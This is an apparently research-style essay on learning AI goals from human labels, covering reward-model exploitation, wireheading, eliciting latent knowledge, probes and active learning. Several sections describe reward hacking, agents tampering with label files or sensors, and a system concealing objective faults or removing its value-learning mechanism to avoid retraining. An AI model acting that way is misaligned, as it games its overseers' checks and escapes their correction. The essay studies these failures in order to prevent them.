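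The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4 should change people's minds about how hard it is to specify human values. He said Yudkowsky and Soares had expected it to be hard to obtain a usable function that judged outcomes about as well as a person does, and that GPT-4 was already close to being one. He did not claim that either had predicted an advanced machine would fail to understand people. A model trained on human writing may well settle on roughly the concept that people have, which also answers Yudkowsky's point that many concepts fit the same labels.

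Yudkowsky and others replied that the difficulty had always been to make a machine act on such judgements. A system can describe perfectly what people want and pursue something else, as Soares's example of contraceptives shows. Barnett's argument partly answers this, because a usable judge can serve as a reward, and training on a reward shapes behaviour. But then the judge has to be right about the unusual cases that an agent finds when it looks for high scores. A robot's reward model also has to work out from video what happened to the plates, whereas the chatbot judges correctly because somebody gave it a truthful description.

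The robot experiments test these last two objections and support them, at least for the models involved. GPT-5 and Gemini can surely explain why a gripper hovering near a cube hasn't picked it up, yet Schroeder and colleagues found that robots trained on the models' scores mostly learned to exploit them. Robometer and RoboReward gave high scores to the wrong drawer.

But a person watching the video would not make these mistakes, since anyone can see which drawer is open. Barnett's argument depends on models judging video as well as people do, and the experiments show that these particular models don't yet. They don't show that a judge as good as a person would fail in the same way. A person would give a low score to opening the wrong drawer, and by the rule of Luo, Xu and colleagues that behaviour would then become rarer with training. Better models may well close this gap, and it looks as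 if more training examples of the right action on the wrong object could fix the drawer problem.

The experiments have little bearing on Yudkowsky's reply. The arm learned to open the middle drawer when the reward was accurate, which fits Barnett's view. But the policy controlling the arm doesn't understand what its developers want, so its behaviour can't show whether a machine that did understand would do what they want.

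## Attaching labels to the agent's world model

A reward model that scores video can at best measure how things look. Soares wanted the labels to change how a system rates outcomes inside its world model, which might avoid this limitation. If developers instead train an image classifier on labelled recordings of people building bridges and of people doing other things, the system can get a high score by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. The developers can add that trick to the negative examples, but they would have to think of all the other tricks in advance too, and the rest of the system may keep learning while the classifier stays the same.

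The system can instead build a world model from its observations, with accurate prediction as the only aim, and the developers can train the classifier on the states that the model infers. If a television is in front of the camera, an accurate model contains a television and a river with no bridge. The classifier can reject that state because nobody has built a bridge, and it can reject a painted backdrop for the same reason, even though the training set contained no backdrops. The system still has to infer the state from its sensors, so it can't distinguish two worlds that would produce the same complete sensor record.

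### An agent that leaves the box alone

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposed scoring the modelled world to address a thought experiment by Ring and Orseau. Their agent can use a *delusion box*, which replaces its sensor readings with any the agent chooses. They argued that an agent built to maximise an observed reward would use the box, because the box can supply the maximum reward at every step. Hibbard's agent instead averages its utility over the states that are possible according to its world model, as in the apricot calculation that used the whole history of readings. The model also covers the box, so a faked reading is not evidence of a good state and does not raise the score.

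In Hibbard's example, the environment consists of three variables, each true or false. The agent sees two of them and gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. The variables follow a fixed rule, except that at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that one of them takes the opposite value. An agent that keeps observing can work out the third variable every time. If it used the box, it would gradually lose track, and its guesses would be right about 78 per cent of the time after 50 steps and 55 per cent after 200, so it leaves the box alone. Hibbard points out that if the rule had no exceptions, an agent that had learned it would have no reason to keep observing. He also acknowledges that he offers examples rather than a proof for a broad class of agents.

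The agent has no world model when it starts, so its designers have to describe the goal and let the agent match the description to something in its model later. Hibbard gives the example "John Smith is healthy", and allows descriptions made of text, images or sounds. A set of labelled photographs would be one such description. If nothing in the model matches the description, the agent fails or keeps looking. Hibbard assumes that a matching method exists but doesn't describe one, although matching is the hard part.

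### What the designers have to supply

A research agenda from 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, lists what Hibbard's framework and a similar one by Daniel Dewey require:

- a type of world-state, meaning a format for describing the world, such as a list of objects and their positions
- a prior over utility functions, meaning a probability for each possible goal before anyone has given a label
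- a rule that links goals, events and observations, so that a label can count as evidence about the goal

With all three, the agent can rate a state by its average utility over the possible goals, weighted by each goal's probability given the labels. Suppose there are two equally probable goals, "a sandwich in the room" and "something in the room that looks like a sandwich". Labels for ordinary sandwiches fit both, so the probabilities stay at 50 per cent. Then a person bites into a plastic sandwich and labels it bad. If the linking rule assumes that people label correctly 95 per cent of the time, the probability of the first goal rises to 95 per cent. If the rule wrongly assumes that people only glance at the food, the agent will treat the same label as a mistake and the probabilities will hardly move.

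Taylor and colleagues consider this a good general framework, but they think formally specifying the three parts will take significant research. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) makes progress on the linking rule by treating a reward as evidence about the goal instead of as the goal itself. This gives the agent a new incentive to shift the evidence towards goals that are easier to satisfy, for example by persuading the labellers to approve of crackers.

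### A sandwich, a photograph and a simulation

Taylor and colleagues also sketch a construction that needs only one labelled state:

1. The system learns a world model, in which a state S is a very long list of numbers.
2. A person puts a sandwich in the room while the system watches. The state that the model infers at that moment becomes the goal state, G.
3. A function φ reduces any state to a short list of numbers, its features.
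4. The system rates each state by how close its features are to those of the goal:

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²

The best possible rating is 0. Comparing complete states would not work well, because moving the clock on the wall might change as many numbers in the state as removing the sandwich. How well the rating works therefore depends on which features φ keeps.

The room in their example has a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button on seeing food. State A contains a real sandwich. In state B, the system has put a printed photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and has fooled the person into pressing the button. The current readings are the same in both states, but if the system moved the camera, the camera would show a sandwich in A and the edge of a sheet of paper in B. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest choosing features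 that make future observations easy to predict, for any actions the system might take. Such features probably have to differ between A and B.

In state C, the system has unplugged its sensors and connected them to a simulated room with a simulated sandwich. The simulation responds to every action just as the real room would, so even a moved camera appears to show a sandwich. With two invented features, the ratings come out as follows:

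| State | Sandwich visible now | Sandwich visible after moving the camera | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: real sandwich | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B: photograph and rock | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| C: simulated room | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues admit that it would be strange for an agent to build a virtual world instead of making a sandwich, but they think this is more likely if the real task is very difficult.

Their tentative answer is to use the past as well, by requiring features to change slowly. Let C′ be the state just before the system enters the simulation. It could still back out and find an empty table, so φ(C′) should be far from φ(G). By the triangle inequality,

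‖φ(C) − φ(G)‖ ≥ ‖φ(C′) − φ(G)‖ − ‖φ(C) − φ(C′)‖

If C′ is 10 units from the goal and the features can move at most 1 unit per step, C must be at least 9 units away, which gives it a rating of −81 or lower.

But the limit alone may only delay a high rating for C. After ten steps inside the simulation, the features could have moved all the way to the goal without exceeding the limit. The limit could also delay credit for an honest delivery, since the table was also empty just before the real sandwich arrived. To keep C's rating low permanently, the features would need to include a lasting record of how the state came about. Taylor and colleagues say only that the idea is worth exploring and needs more work.

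### Distance in a learned space

Engineers now use nearly the same formula in working planners. *LeWorldModel*, or LeWM, turns each camera image into a list of 192 numbers called a *latent*, and learns to predict how actions change it. It then searches for actions whose predicted latent is closest, by squared distance, to the latent of a goal image. This is Taylor and colleagues' U, with the encoder as φ and the goal image as the only success example. The tests don't include misleading camera input, such as from a photograph of a sandwich or an unplugged camera, so they only show how well the formula works when the input is genuine.

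It does badly over long distances, even in TwoRoom, a simple world where a dot has to move from one room to another through a doorway. You, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* that LeWM reached 91 per cent of goals that were 25 steps away but only 27 per cent of those 75 steps away. In the failed attempts they examined, the dot got stuck in a place far from the goal whose latent scored better than those of nearby places.

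Singh (2026; not the Singh of the robot experiments) measured the same problem in a reproduction of LeWM in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*. The average latent distance between two positions rose from 15.9 when they were under 20 units apart to 20.7 at 100 to 120 units, then fell to 19.9 beyond 150. A dot that moved away from its goal could therefore improve its score. But the latents contained the dot's position almost perfectly, since a linear formula fitted to 350 labelled positions recovered new positions from the latents with an average error of 1.7 units.

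Singh then changed only the score, not the world model. For goals 100 steps away, the success rate rose from 26 to 88 per cent when the planner measured the distance between recovered positions, and to 98 per cent when it used a small network trained to estimate the number of steps between two images. This network measured distance less accurately, but it gave higher estimates for pairs of images on opposite sides of the wall, where the dot has to go round through the door.

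One researcher's results in one toy world would be weak evidence alone, but You et al. confirm the main point with a different repair. When they measured distance along a path through neighbouring latents instead of in a straight line, success at the longest distances rose on all four of their tasks, including pushing a block. A general reason, according to *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, a 2026 review of latent states, is that two states can look alike even though an agent can do quite different things from each. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) adds that the latents keep details irrelevant to the task.

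This is partly encouraging for labelling, because the missing information was already in the model and a few hundred labels were enough to extract it. But a program generated those labels, and Singh already knew that position was what mattered.

Singh also found a problem that might affect any goal classifier attached to a world model, because people label states that have occurred and the planner needs scores for predicted ones. With the original LeWM weights, the learned network reached only 34 per cent of goals, compared with 70 per cent for the linear formula. That model's predicted latents had drifted away from the latents of real images, and a network fitted to real latents extrapolated badly. Adding predicted latents to the network's training data reduced the errors but did not close the gap.

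### Diamonds without carbon atoms

Soares warns that labels can stop referring to anything, and gives the example of programmers who want a system to produce diamond. Their physics treats atoms as the basic units. They label each training outcome by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's world model. Later the system works out that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and its new model has no basic unit that corresponds to carbon. The tool may then find no carbon, in which case every outcome gets the same rating.

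The system would keep acting, because it would still give a tiny probability to the old physics, the only case in which its choices affect the rating. Suppose that probability is one in a billion. Plan X makes 10 diamonds under either physics, while plan Y makes none under the new physics and 1,000 under the old. Plan X rates 10 × 10⁻⁹ and plan Y rates 1,000 × 10⁻⁹, so the system picks Y, even though by its own model Y will almost certainly make no diamonds.

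Researchers call the problem of finding what the labels originally referred to inside a new model *ontology identification*. The obvious remedy is to keep the original sensor recordings, use the new model to infer what happened in them, and refit the classifier. Given the recordings of diamonds, the classifier should then learn to pick out nuclei with six protons. Soares thinks this approach is promising but a long way from usable. People rarely think about their surroundings at the level of atoms, so he expects a solution to need models with several levels of description and a way to tell which level a label belongs to.

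### The labels as the goal

Each time the classifier is refitted, it may also learn the wrong concept. A world model detailed enough to contain the bridge may also contain the people who labelled the recordings and the file in which they saved their labels. The classifier could then learn that the goal is "whatever was labelled good in training", which fits the labels at least as well as "a bridge" does, and better if anybody made a mistake. An agent pursuing that goal would have more reason to change the labels in the file than to build a bridge. More negative examples can't rule this concept out, because it fits every new label by definition.

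The advantage can be large. Suppose people label 1,000 recordings and get 10 wrong, and an idealised learner assumes that people make mistakes 1 per cent of the time. If the goal is a bridge, the probability of exactly these labels is

0.99⁹⁹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻²⁵

If the goal is whatever people labelled good, the labels have probability 1. A learner that halves a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra bit in its description would still choose the bridge if the rival took more than 81 extra bits to describe, which is about ten characters of text. Collecting more labels of the same quality makes the problem worse, because with 10,000 labels and the same error rate, the rival could be 808 bits longer and score equally well.

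Neural networks don't weigh every hypothesis in this way, and their inductive bias may well favour bridges. Developers could also give the classifier only the part of the model that represents the river, leaving out the office where people do the labelling. But then they have to find the river in a model the system built for itself, which is ontology identification again. They could instead ask people to judge invented worlds in which nobody labels anything, provided they can describe those worlds in terms people understand.

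### Translator or simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, sharpen the objection with a rival that a network might more plausibly learn. They imagine a vault containing a diamond, a camera and a lot of machinery, which an AI operates to stop thieves. A *predictor* takes the camera's footage so far and a possible plan, and outputs the video that would follow. People judge such videos, a model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI carries out the plan whose predicted video scores best. Some plans are far too complicated for anyone to understand, and one of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake that looks perfect on camera.

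Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must somehow represent the swap, because it could hardly predict the video correctly otherwise. They want to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply the right answers for simple plans that they fully understand. Christiano and colleagues hope the reporter will also answer correctly for plans that people don't fully understand.

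They describe two reporters that would do equally well in training. The *direct translator* finds what the predictor has inferred about the diamond and puts it into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, for example, the translator looks up where the diamond is and checks whether that point lies inside the vault. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the plan and the predicted video alone, and gives that answer. On simple plans the person is right, so the two reporters agree. After a perfect swap, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes. If people make any mistakes in the training data, the simulator fits the data better.

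Better labels don't obviously help. Suppose the person operating the vault tries to fool other people and then labels what really happened. A person could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software, and the operator uses flaw 9. An observer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 concludes that nothing happened, so a reporter that copies this observer gets the example wrong. A reporter that simulates an observer who checks all 100 flaws gets it right. But it would still miss any tampering that no person could think of, which is when people need the reporter most.

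None of this shows that training would produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues say that it isn't obvious which reporter a network would learn, and that they reject any method for which they can describe a plausible case of failure, which is a very strict standard. The translator might be easier to learn, because it can use work that the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to model a human mind. In 2021 they hoped for significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

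### Reading answers from inside a network

Most experiments on this question use language models, because researchers can easily compare a model's output with what its internal activity contains. They usually train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes this activity as input. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Their best probe recovered 89 per cent of the difference in accuracy between the truthful and untruthful settings, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those it was trained on.

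Later work finds the same gap in models that nobody trained to make errors. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe picked out the right answer in 74 per cent of cases where the model had given a wrong one, compared with about 2 per cent for guessing. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports a success rate of over 90 per cent for sums. It considers whether the probe had simply learned to do the sums itself, but tentatively concludes that the probe refines partial information already in the network. For *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers altered text while each of 19 models was still writing it. Every model assigned a lower probability to the text after the change, but almost none of the replies mentioned tampering. The few that noted something odd described it as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the question.

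So the information is often there, but to train a probe on correct answers, someone has to know them, and in the vault nobody does. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that don't need those answers. Some used no labels at all. One of these looks for a direction in the network's activity along which a statement and its negation always get opposite, confident scores. Another method, close to Christiano and colleagues' first proposal, trained a probe on easy labelled statements about which of two things is larger and then applied it to harder questions.

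The methods tended to find whatever feature was most prominent in the model, which was often not the truth. In one test, they had to identify the correct solution to a maths problem. Most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points when the prompt included a character's agreement with a randomly chosen solution, but by less than 5 when it included extra punctuation. In another test, with a prompt about whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. This is worryingly similar to the human simulator, because the methods can pick up what a person in the prompt believes instead of what is true.

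*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a 2025 paper, shows a simpler limit of learning without human labels. It tested a method on an invented person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and the method did no better than chance at guessing which poems this person would like. More knowledge of poetry would not have helped. Presumably, a household's idea of a tidy kitchen is less arbitrary than this preference but, unlike arithmetic, can't be worked out from general knowledge alone, so a developer would still need some labels from the people who live there.

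Canavan and colleagues also tested a case like the vault, in which bad examples are rare. The task was to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones after seeing examples of which all or 99 per cent were safe. The score is the chance that a malicious sequence ranks as more suspicious than a safe one. No method that learned from these examples scored above 0.75. The probe trained on the easy comparisons instead scored a remarkable 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 with a model of 8 billion. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. Both models also date from 2024 and had to answer without reasoning in writing first, so stronger systems may do better. Combining several methods helped only in some cases.

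The researchers in these experiments knew the right answers, so they could see when a method failed. In a real vault, the reporter could fail without anyone noticing, and its confidence might be just as high when it was wrong. Canavan and colleagues mixed the maths problems with political claims that have no agreed answer, which a good method should score near the middle. All the methods without direct supervision were about as confident on the political claims as on the maths, so developers could not have used low confidence to find cases that needed human judgement.

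## Asking people to label the unclear cases

If a classifier's confidence doesn't show which cases need human judgement, developers need another way to find them. An old story about a tank detector illustrates what to look for. In the story, researchers photographed woods with and without hidden tanks and trained a program to tell the two sets apart. It did extremely well, even on photographs kept out of its training data, but failed on new ones. All the pictures with tanks came from a cloudy day and all the others from a sunny day, so the program had learned to tell them apart by brightness.

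That is Soares's version. Taylor and colleagues cite the same 1992 source for a version in which the US army wants to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* calls the story a fable and has the tanks appear on the sunny days. The story may never have happened. Taylor and colleagues heard a similar one first-hand from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. A classifier in his laboratory seemed remarkably good at telling types of bug apart on microscope slides, but it relied on the size of the bubbles, which depended on the day the slide was made.

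### Rules that fit the same labels

The tank photographs are a case of *inductive ambiguity*, in which several rules fit all the labels but disagree on states that the agent may reach. In *active learning*, the program chooses which examples people label. A common approach is to keep every rule that fits the labels so far and to ask about an example on which those rules disagree. With Soares's version of the story and two rules, it works like this:

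| Photograph | Person's label | "Contains a tank" | "Is dark" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, cloudy day | yes | yes | yes |
| No tank, sunny day | no | no | no |
| Tank, sunny day | not yet labelled | yes | no |
| No tank, cloudy day | not yet labelled | no | yes |

Another thousand labels for the kinds of photograph in the top two rows would not eliminate either rule, but a label for one photograph of a tank in sunshine would. If the person answers yes, the brightness rule is wrong.

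If the program also considers "contains a tank and is dark" and "contains a tank or is dark", it needs both of the missing labels instead of just one. If each question splits the remaining rules in half, 20 questions are enough to find the right rule among about a million.

A program can also ask the wrong questions. Arbital describes one that has learned only the brightness rule and tries to find the cut-off. It shows the user meaningless patterns of intermediate brightness, and the confused user labels them all "not tanks". The program then learns that a picture has to be very bright to count as a tank. The user's labels were all correct, but the program still relies on brightness because it asked where the cut-off was instead of looking for a different rule.

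### What a guarantee requires

*Knows What It Knows* (KWIK) learning can guarantee that a learner makes no serious mistakes. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk, describes it as a game. The learner has a set of candidate rules, one of which is correct. Examples arrive one at a time. For each, the learner either states the probability that a person would label it positive, or declines to answer and sees a person's label. It loses if any stated probability is wrong by more than a fixed margin. It therefore answers only when all the rules that have done well so far roughly agree.

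The guarantee is easy to see if the labels are always correct and every rule answers yes or no. Whenever the learner declines to answer, the remaining rules disagree, so the label eliminates at least one of them. With N rules, the learner declines at most N − 1 times and never gives a wrong answer. This holds for examples in any order, even if an agent or an adversary chooses them.

But efficient methods exist only for simple cases, such as a short list of rules or weighted sums of a few numbers. For Yudkowsky's black-and-white images, a limit of one question fewer than the number of possible concepts is too high to be useful. The correct rule also has to be among the candidates. If every candidate depends on brightness, they may all agree and be wrong. Taylor and colleagues mention a version that allows for the correct rule being missing, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially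 with the number of inputs, even for weighted sums.

Methods that allow richer rules usually assume that the examples the program encounters in use resemble those it could ask about in training. An agent's actions can break this assumption. Taylor and colleagues imagine the Soviets disguising their tanks once they learn that the detector is in use. In the apricot example, the agent itself caused such a change by switching to wax.

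### A robot that asks about its apparent successes

In Singh and colleagues' method, the robot's program picks, at fixed intervals, the camera image with the highest predicted probability of success from those recorded since the last question, and asks a person whether it really shows a success. Asking about the images the classifier was least sure of, a standard method, did not work well. They explain that the classifier doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. The policy is trained to get high scores, so the errors it exploits are false positives, which occur only among images with high scores.

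They tested the questions with and without VICE, the method that treats every state the agent visits as a failure. Success rates are out of ten trials:

| Task | Questions | Training time | Questions alone | VICE alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug onto coaster | 25 | 90 minutes | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Cloth over box | 50 | 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book onto shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 60% | 100% |

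People labelled less than half a per cent of the steps in each run. Combining VICE with questions probably works so well because each method corrects a different kind of error. With VICE, a "no" adds nothing, since the state is already a negative example. A "yes" adds a new success example, which helps with VICE's tendency to give low scores to successes that nobody photographed. With questions alone, the "no" answers have to remove all the false positives, and 75 answers were apparently too few for the bookshelf.

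One weakness of choosing questions this way is that the robot is unlikely to ask about a real success that its classifier scores low. Singh and colleagues also regard about 50 questions per run as a burden, and the answers for one task don't help with the next. For anything dangerous, a more serious problem is that the robot can ask about a state only after it has been there.

### Judging behaviour before it happens

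Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoid this by having people judge imagined behaviour. In their method, ReQueST, a program first learns a world model from recordings of random actions. It then uses the model to invent short sequences of behaviour, and the user marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The program trains a classifier on the marks and repeats the process until the user is satisfied, and only then does the agent act. The reward for a step is

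R = p(good) × R_good + p(unsafe) × R_unsafe + p(neutral) × R_neutral

The p's are the classifier's probabilities, averaged over four networks, and the developers choose the three constants. In a navigation task, Reddy and colleagues used 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral, so that the agent would stay well away from a trap. In a car-racing game they used 10, −1 and 0, so that the car would not drive too cautiously. Suppose a step has a 60 per cent chance of being good, 10 per cent of being unsafe and 30 per cent of being neutral. Its reward is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 with the navigation constants and 6 − 0.1 = 5.9 with the racing ones, so the reward depends on the developers' judgement about risk as well as on the labels.

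The program invents four kinds of behaviour for people to judge:

- behaviour on which the four networks disagree most, as in ordinary active learning
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, to catch false positives
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of danger
- behaviour as different as possible from anything already labelled

In the navigation task, the agent trained in the lower left of a square, with the goal further up and to the right and a trap near the upper right corner. From the first demonstrations, the reward model extrapolated that going even further up and to the right was better still. The invented positions it scored highest were therefore in the upper right corner, and the user labelled them neutral before any agent had gone there. When Reddy and colleagues then started the agent in that corner, next to the trap, it never entered the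 trap, while agents trained on labels for real behaviour failed 75 per cent of the time.

The comparison somewhat favoured ReQueST, because the other methods had almost no chance of asking about the trap. When the agent started from the same place in training and in the test, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and sometimes worse. The racing game is better evidence for ReQueST, which outperformed the others there even though the starting conditions stayed the same and the agent worked from images. This was mainly because the other methods rarely asked about driving off the road. ReQueST's performance fell most when it didn't ask about the lowest-reward behaviour.

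All of these "users" were programs that knew the true reward, so the experiments don't show whether people could do the labelling. It would be tedious, since one round of four racing clips, each 50 steps long, requires 200 labels. People would also have to understand the clips. Reddy and colleagues' method can depart from realistic behaviour to ask more informative questions. This was essential in the navigation task, but in the racing game it made the clips incomprehensible, and the method worked best there when every clip followed the world model.

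### More useful questions

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) tested DROPJ, a successor to ReQueST, with real people in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. They object that ReQueST keeps the user waiting while it computes each new round of questions. In DROPJ, the user instead drives around the learned simulator for a few minutes, free to crash, and the program cuts the recording into clips. The user then compares pairs of clips and says whether safety was the reason for each choice.

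The reason for a preference changes the training target. For example, a preference based on safety might count as a 100 per cent preference and any other as 75 per cent. In the Bradley-Terry model, 75 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 1.1 in total reward, while with a target of 100 per cent, training keeps pushing the two totals apart. Kazantzidis and colleagues report that letting the user drive greatly reduced computing time, and that using the reasons could make the car significantly safer in the respects users cared about, but sometimes worsened performance or other aspects of safety.

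*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses flaws in a person's demonstrations to choose what to ask about. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee and avoids a laptop, but pays little attention to how close the mug comes to a bystander. The robot detects this, so it keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it inferred about the bystander, and assumes that an apple on the table doesn't matter. It then shows the person two movements that differ in their distance from the bystander, and tells them to concentrate on that distance. In simulation, starting from the revised beliefs beat standard active learning by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot asked few questions. In a user study, the revised beliefs and the explanations each helped significantly, and combining them helped more.

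### Sticking to ordinary examples

An agent can also respond to ambiguity by avoiding the unclear cases. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that has to make screwdrivers after seeing 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 of other objects. The simplest rule that separates the two sets may accept an extremely tiny screwdriver, which is cheaper to make. The strictest rule accepts only the 10,000 originals, which the system can't copy perfectly, so it can't make any screwdrivers. Taylor and colleagues want a *conservative concept* between these two, so that the system makes a fairly average screwdriver.

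One proposal is to accept only what is unambiguously positive, for example by requiring every rule that fits the labels to accept the object. But the result depends on which rules are considered. If they include the strictest rule, only exact copies of the positive examples pass. In the tank example, if they include "contains a tank and is dark", the detector misses every tank in sunshine.

Another way is to require every feature of a new object to lie within the usual range. Suppose the system measures 100 independent features and rejects any object that falls in the most unusual 1 per cent on any of them. An ordinary screwdriver then passes with a probability of only 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Measuring fewer features would let more ordinary objects pass, but the system may then miss something strange about an object. Taylor and colleagues are unsure whether "conservative" describes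 a natural class of concepts.

This approach is attractive because one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. MIRI gives the example of a system that rejects some perfectly good sandwiches but never accepts a toxic one. Rejecting some good options is acceptable when ordinary solutions are plentiful, but it is a problem when people want the agent to find something new, such as a cure for a disease, because a good new solution will look unusual too.

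### Judging invented worlds

People can label imaginary worlds, which could help eliminate the rule "whatever people labelled good". That rule fits every real label by definition. Suppose the developers describe a world in which a bridge crosses the river and nobody has ever labelled anything. This world fits the rule "a bridge" but not "whatever people labelled good", so a person who labels it good eliminates the second rule. However, the classifier must receive only the imaginary world, because otherwise it could learn to look up the new label in the developers' files.

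The labels still fit a similar rule, "whatever people would label good if they saw it". To rule this out, the developers could describe a painted backdrop that every visitor mistakes for a bridge. The labeller would mark it bad because the description mentions the paint, which nobody in that world knows about. Descriptions can therefore settle cases like this one, where any photograph would fool the labeller too.

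People could also judge the rules directly instead of cases. Either way, somebody still has to translate between the system's world model and terms that people understand, which is the problem of ontology identification. When the system invents the case, people also need an honest description of it, and the racing clips show that even a short video can be hard to interpret.

### Questions that miss the point

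A person may understand a question and still miss what matters in it. *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. Unless the AI already treats the genocide as important enough to point out, the person probably won't notice it and will rank the worlds about equally. Merker and colleagues' explanations address this problem, but they can direct attention only to features the robot has already identified as uncertain.

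The opposite failure is to ask about everything. Soares describes a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. By the time it asks whether happy-looking people need to have brains, the programmers have long since lost interest. This worry now looks less serious, because a language model can be used to judge that people care more about brains than about wind. Merker and colleagues already use one to judge which features are irrelevant to a task. But their robot starts with a list of candidate features, and it can't ask about anything that isn't on the list.

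Measuring disagreement between networks doesn't remove this limit. ReQueST's four networks learn from the same labels and differ only in their random starting weights. If such networks learned from the original tank photographs, all four might classify by brightness, and they would then agree about a tank in sunshine.

Arbital suggests a check that doesn't need a second rule in advance. The program generates random examples of the concept it has learned, and a second classifier tries to tell them from the real positive examples. Random dark images look nothing like photographs of tanks in a forest, so the second classifier would easily tell them apart. Its success would show that the positive examples have something in common that the brightness rule leaves out, but a person would still have to say whether the missing feature is the tanks or the trees.

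### Reasons not to ask

A commenter on Arbital's article argues that a moderately sophisticated system could work out what a person would say about an unfamiliar image, so what matters is whether it has a motive to care. Suppose a system can either build smiling animatronic faces or help people, and is considering two rules for what its labels meant. One rule gives 1 to the faces and 0 to helping, and the other does the reverse. The system can find out which rule is right by asking a person.

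| The system | Expected value of acting now | Expected value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| thinks each rule has a 50% chance | 0.5 | 1 |
| thinks the rule for faces has a 99% chance | 0.99 | 1 |
| maximises its current score, which comes from the rule for faces | 1 | 0 |

The system in the top row has a strong reason to ask. The one in the middle row gains only 0.01 by asking, so it will act without asking if the penalty for a question is larger than that. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives every question a penalty and caps the total, which is sensible when people's time is limited. But a penalty like this discourages questions most when the system is confidently wrong, and neural networks are often overconfident.

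Asking works against the current goal of the system in the bottom row, because the answer would retrain it to help people. It might remove its own value-learning mechanism, as Soares warned, or avoid retraining in a less obvious way. Taylor and colleagues note that a system has an incentive to conceal a fault in its objective if it knows its programmers would repair it. For example, it might keep asking questions but choose only those whose answers would not change its objective.

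The top and bottom rows differ in whether the system treats its current score as evidence about the goal or as the goal itself. Designers could try to lock the learning mechanism so the system can't alter it. Soares doubts that anyone could trust such a lock once the system can model and modify itself, and would prefer a system that gives low ratings to any action that removes the mechanism.

The robots and simulated agents described above have no such choice. Singh and colleagues' program asks on a fixed schedule, and the policy can only move the arm. In ReQueST, people finish labelling before the agent acts, so the agent cannot interfere with the labels. It also cannot ask about a situation that the world model failed to predict.
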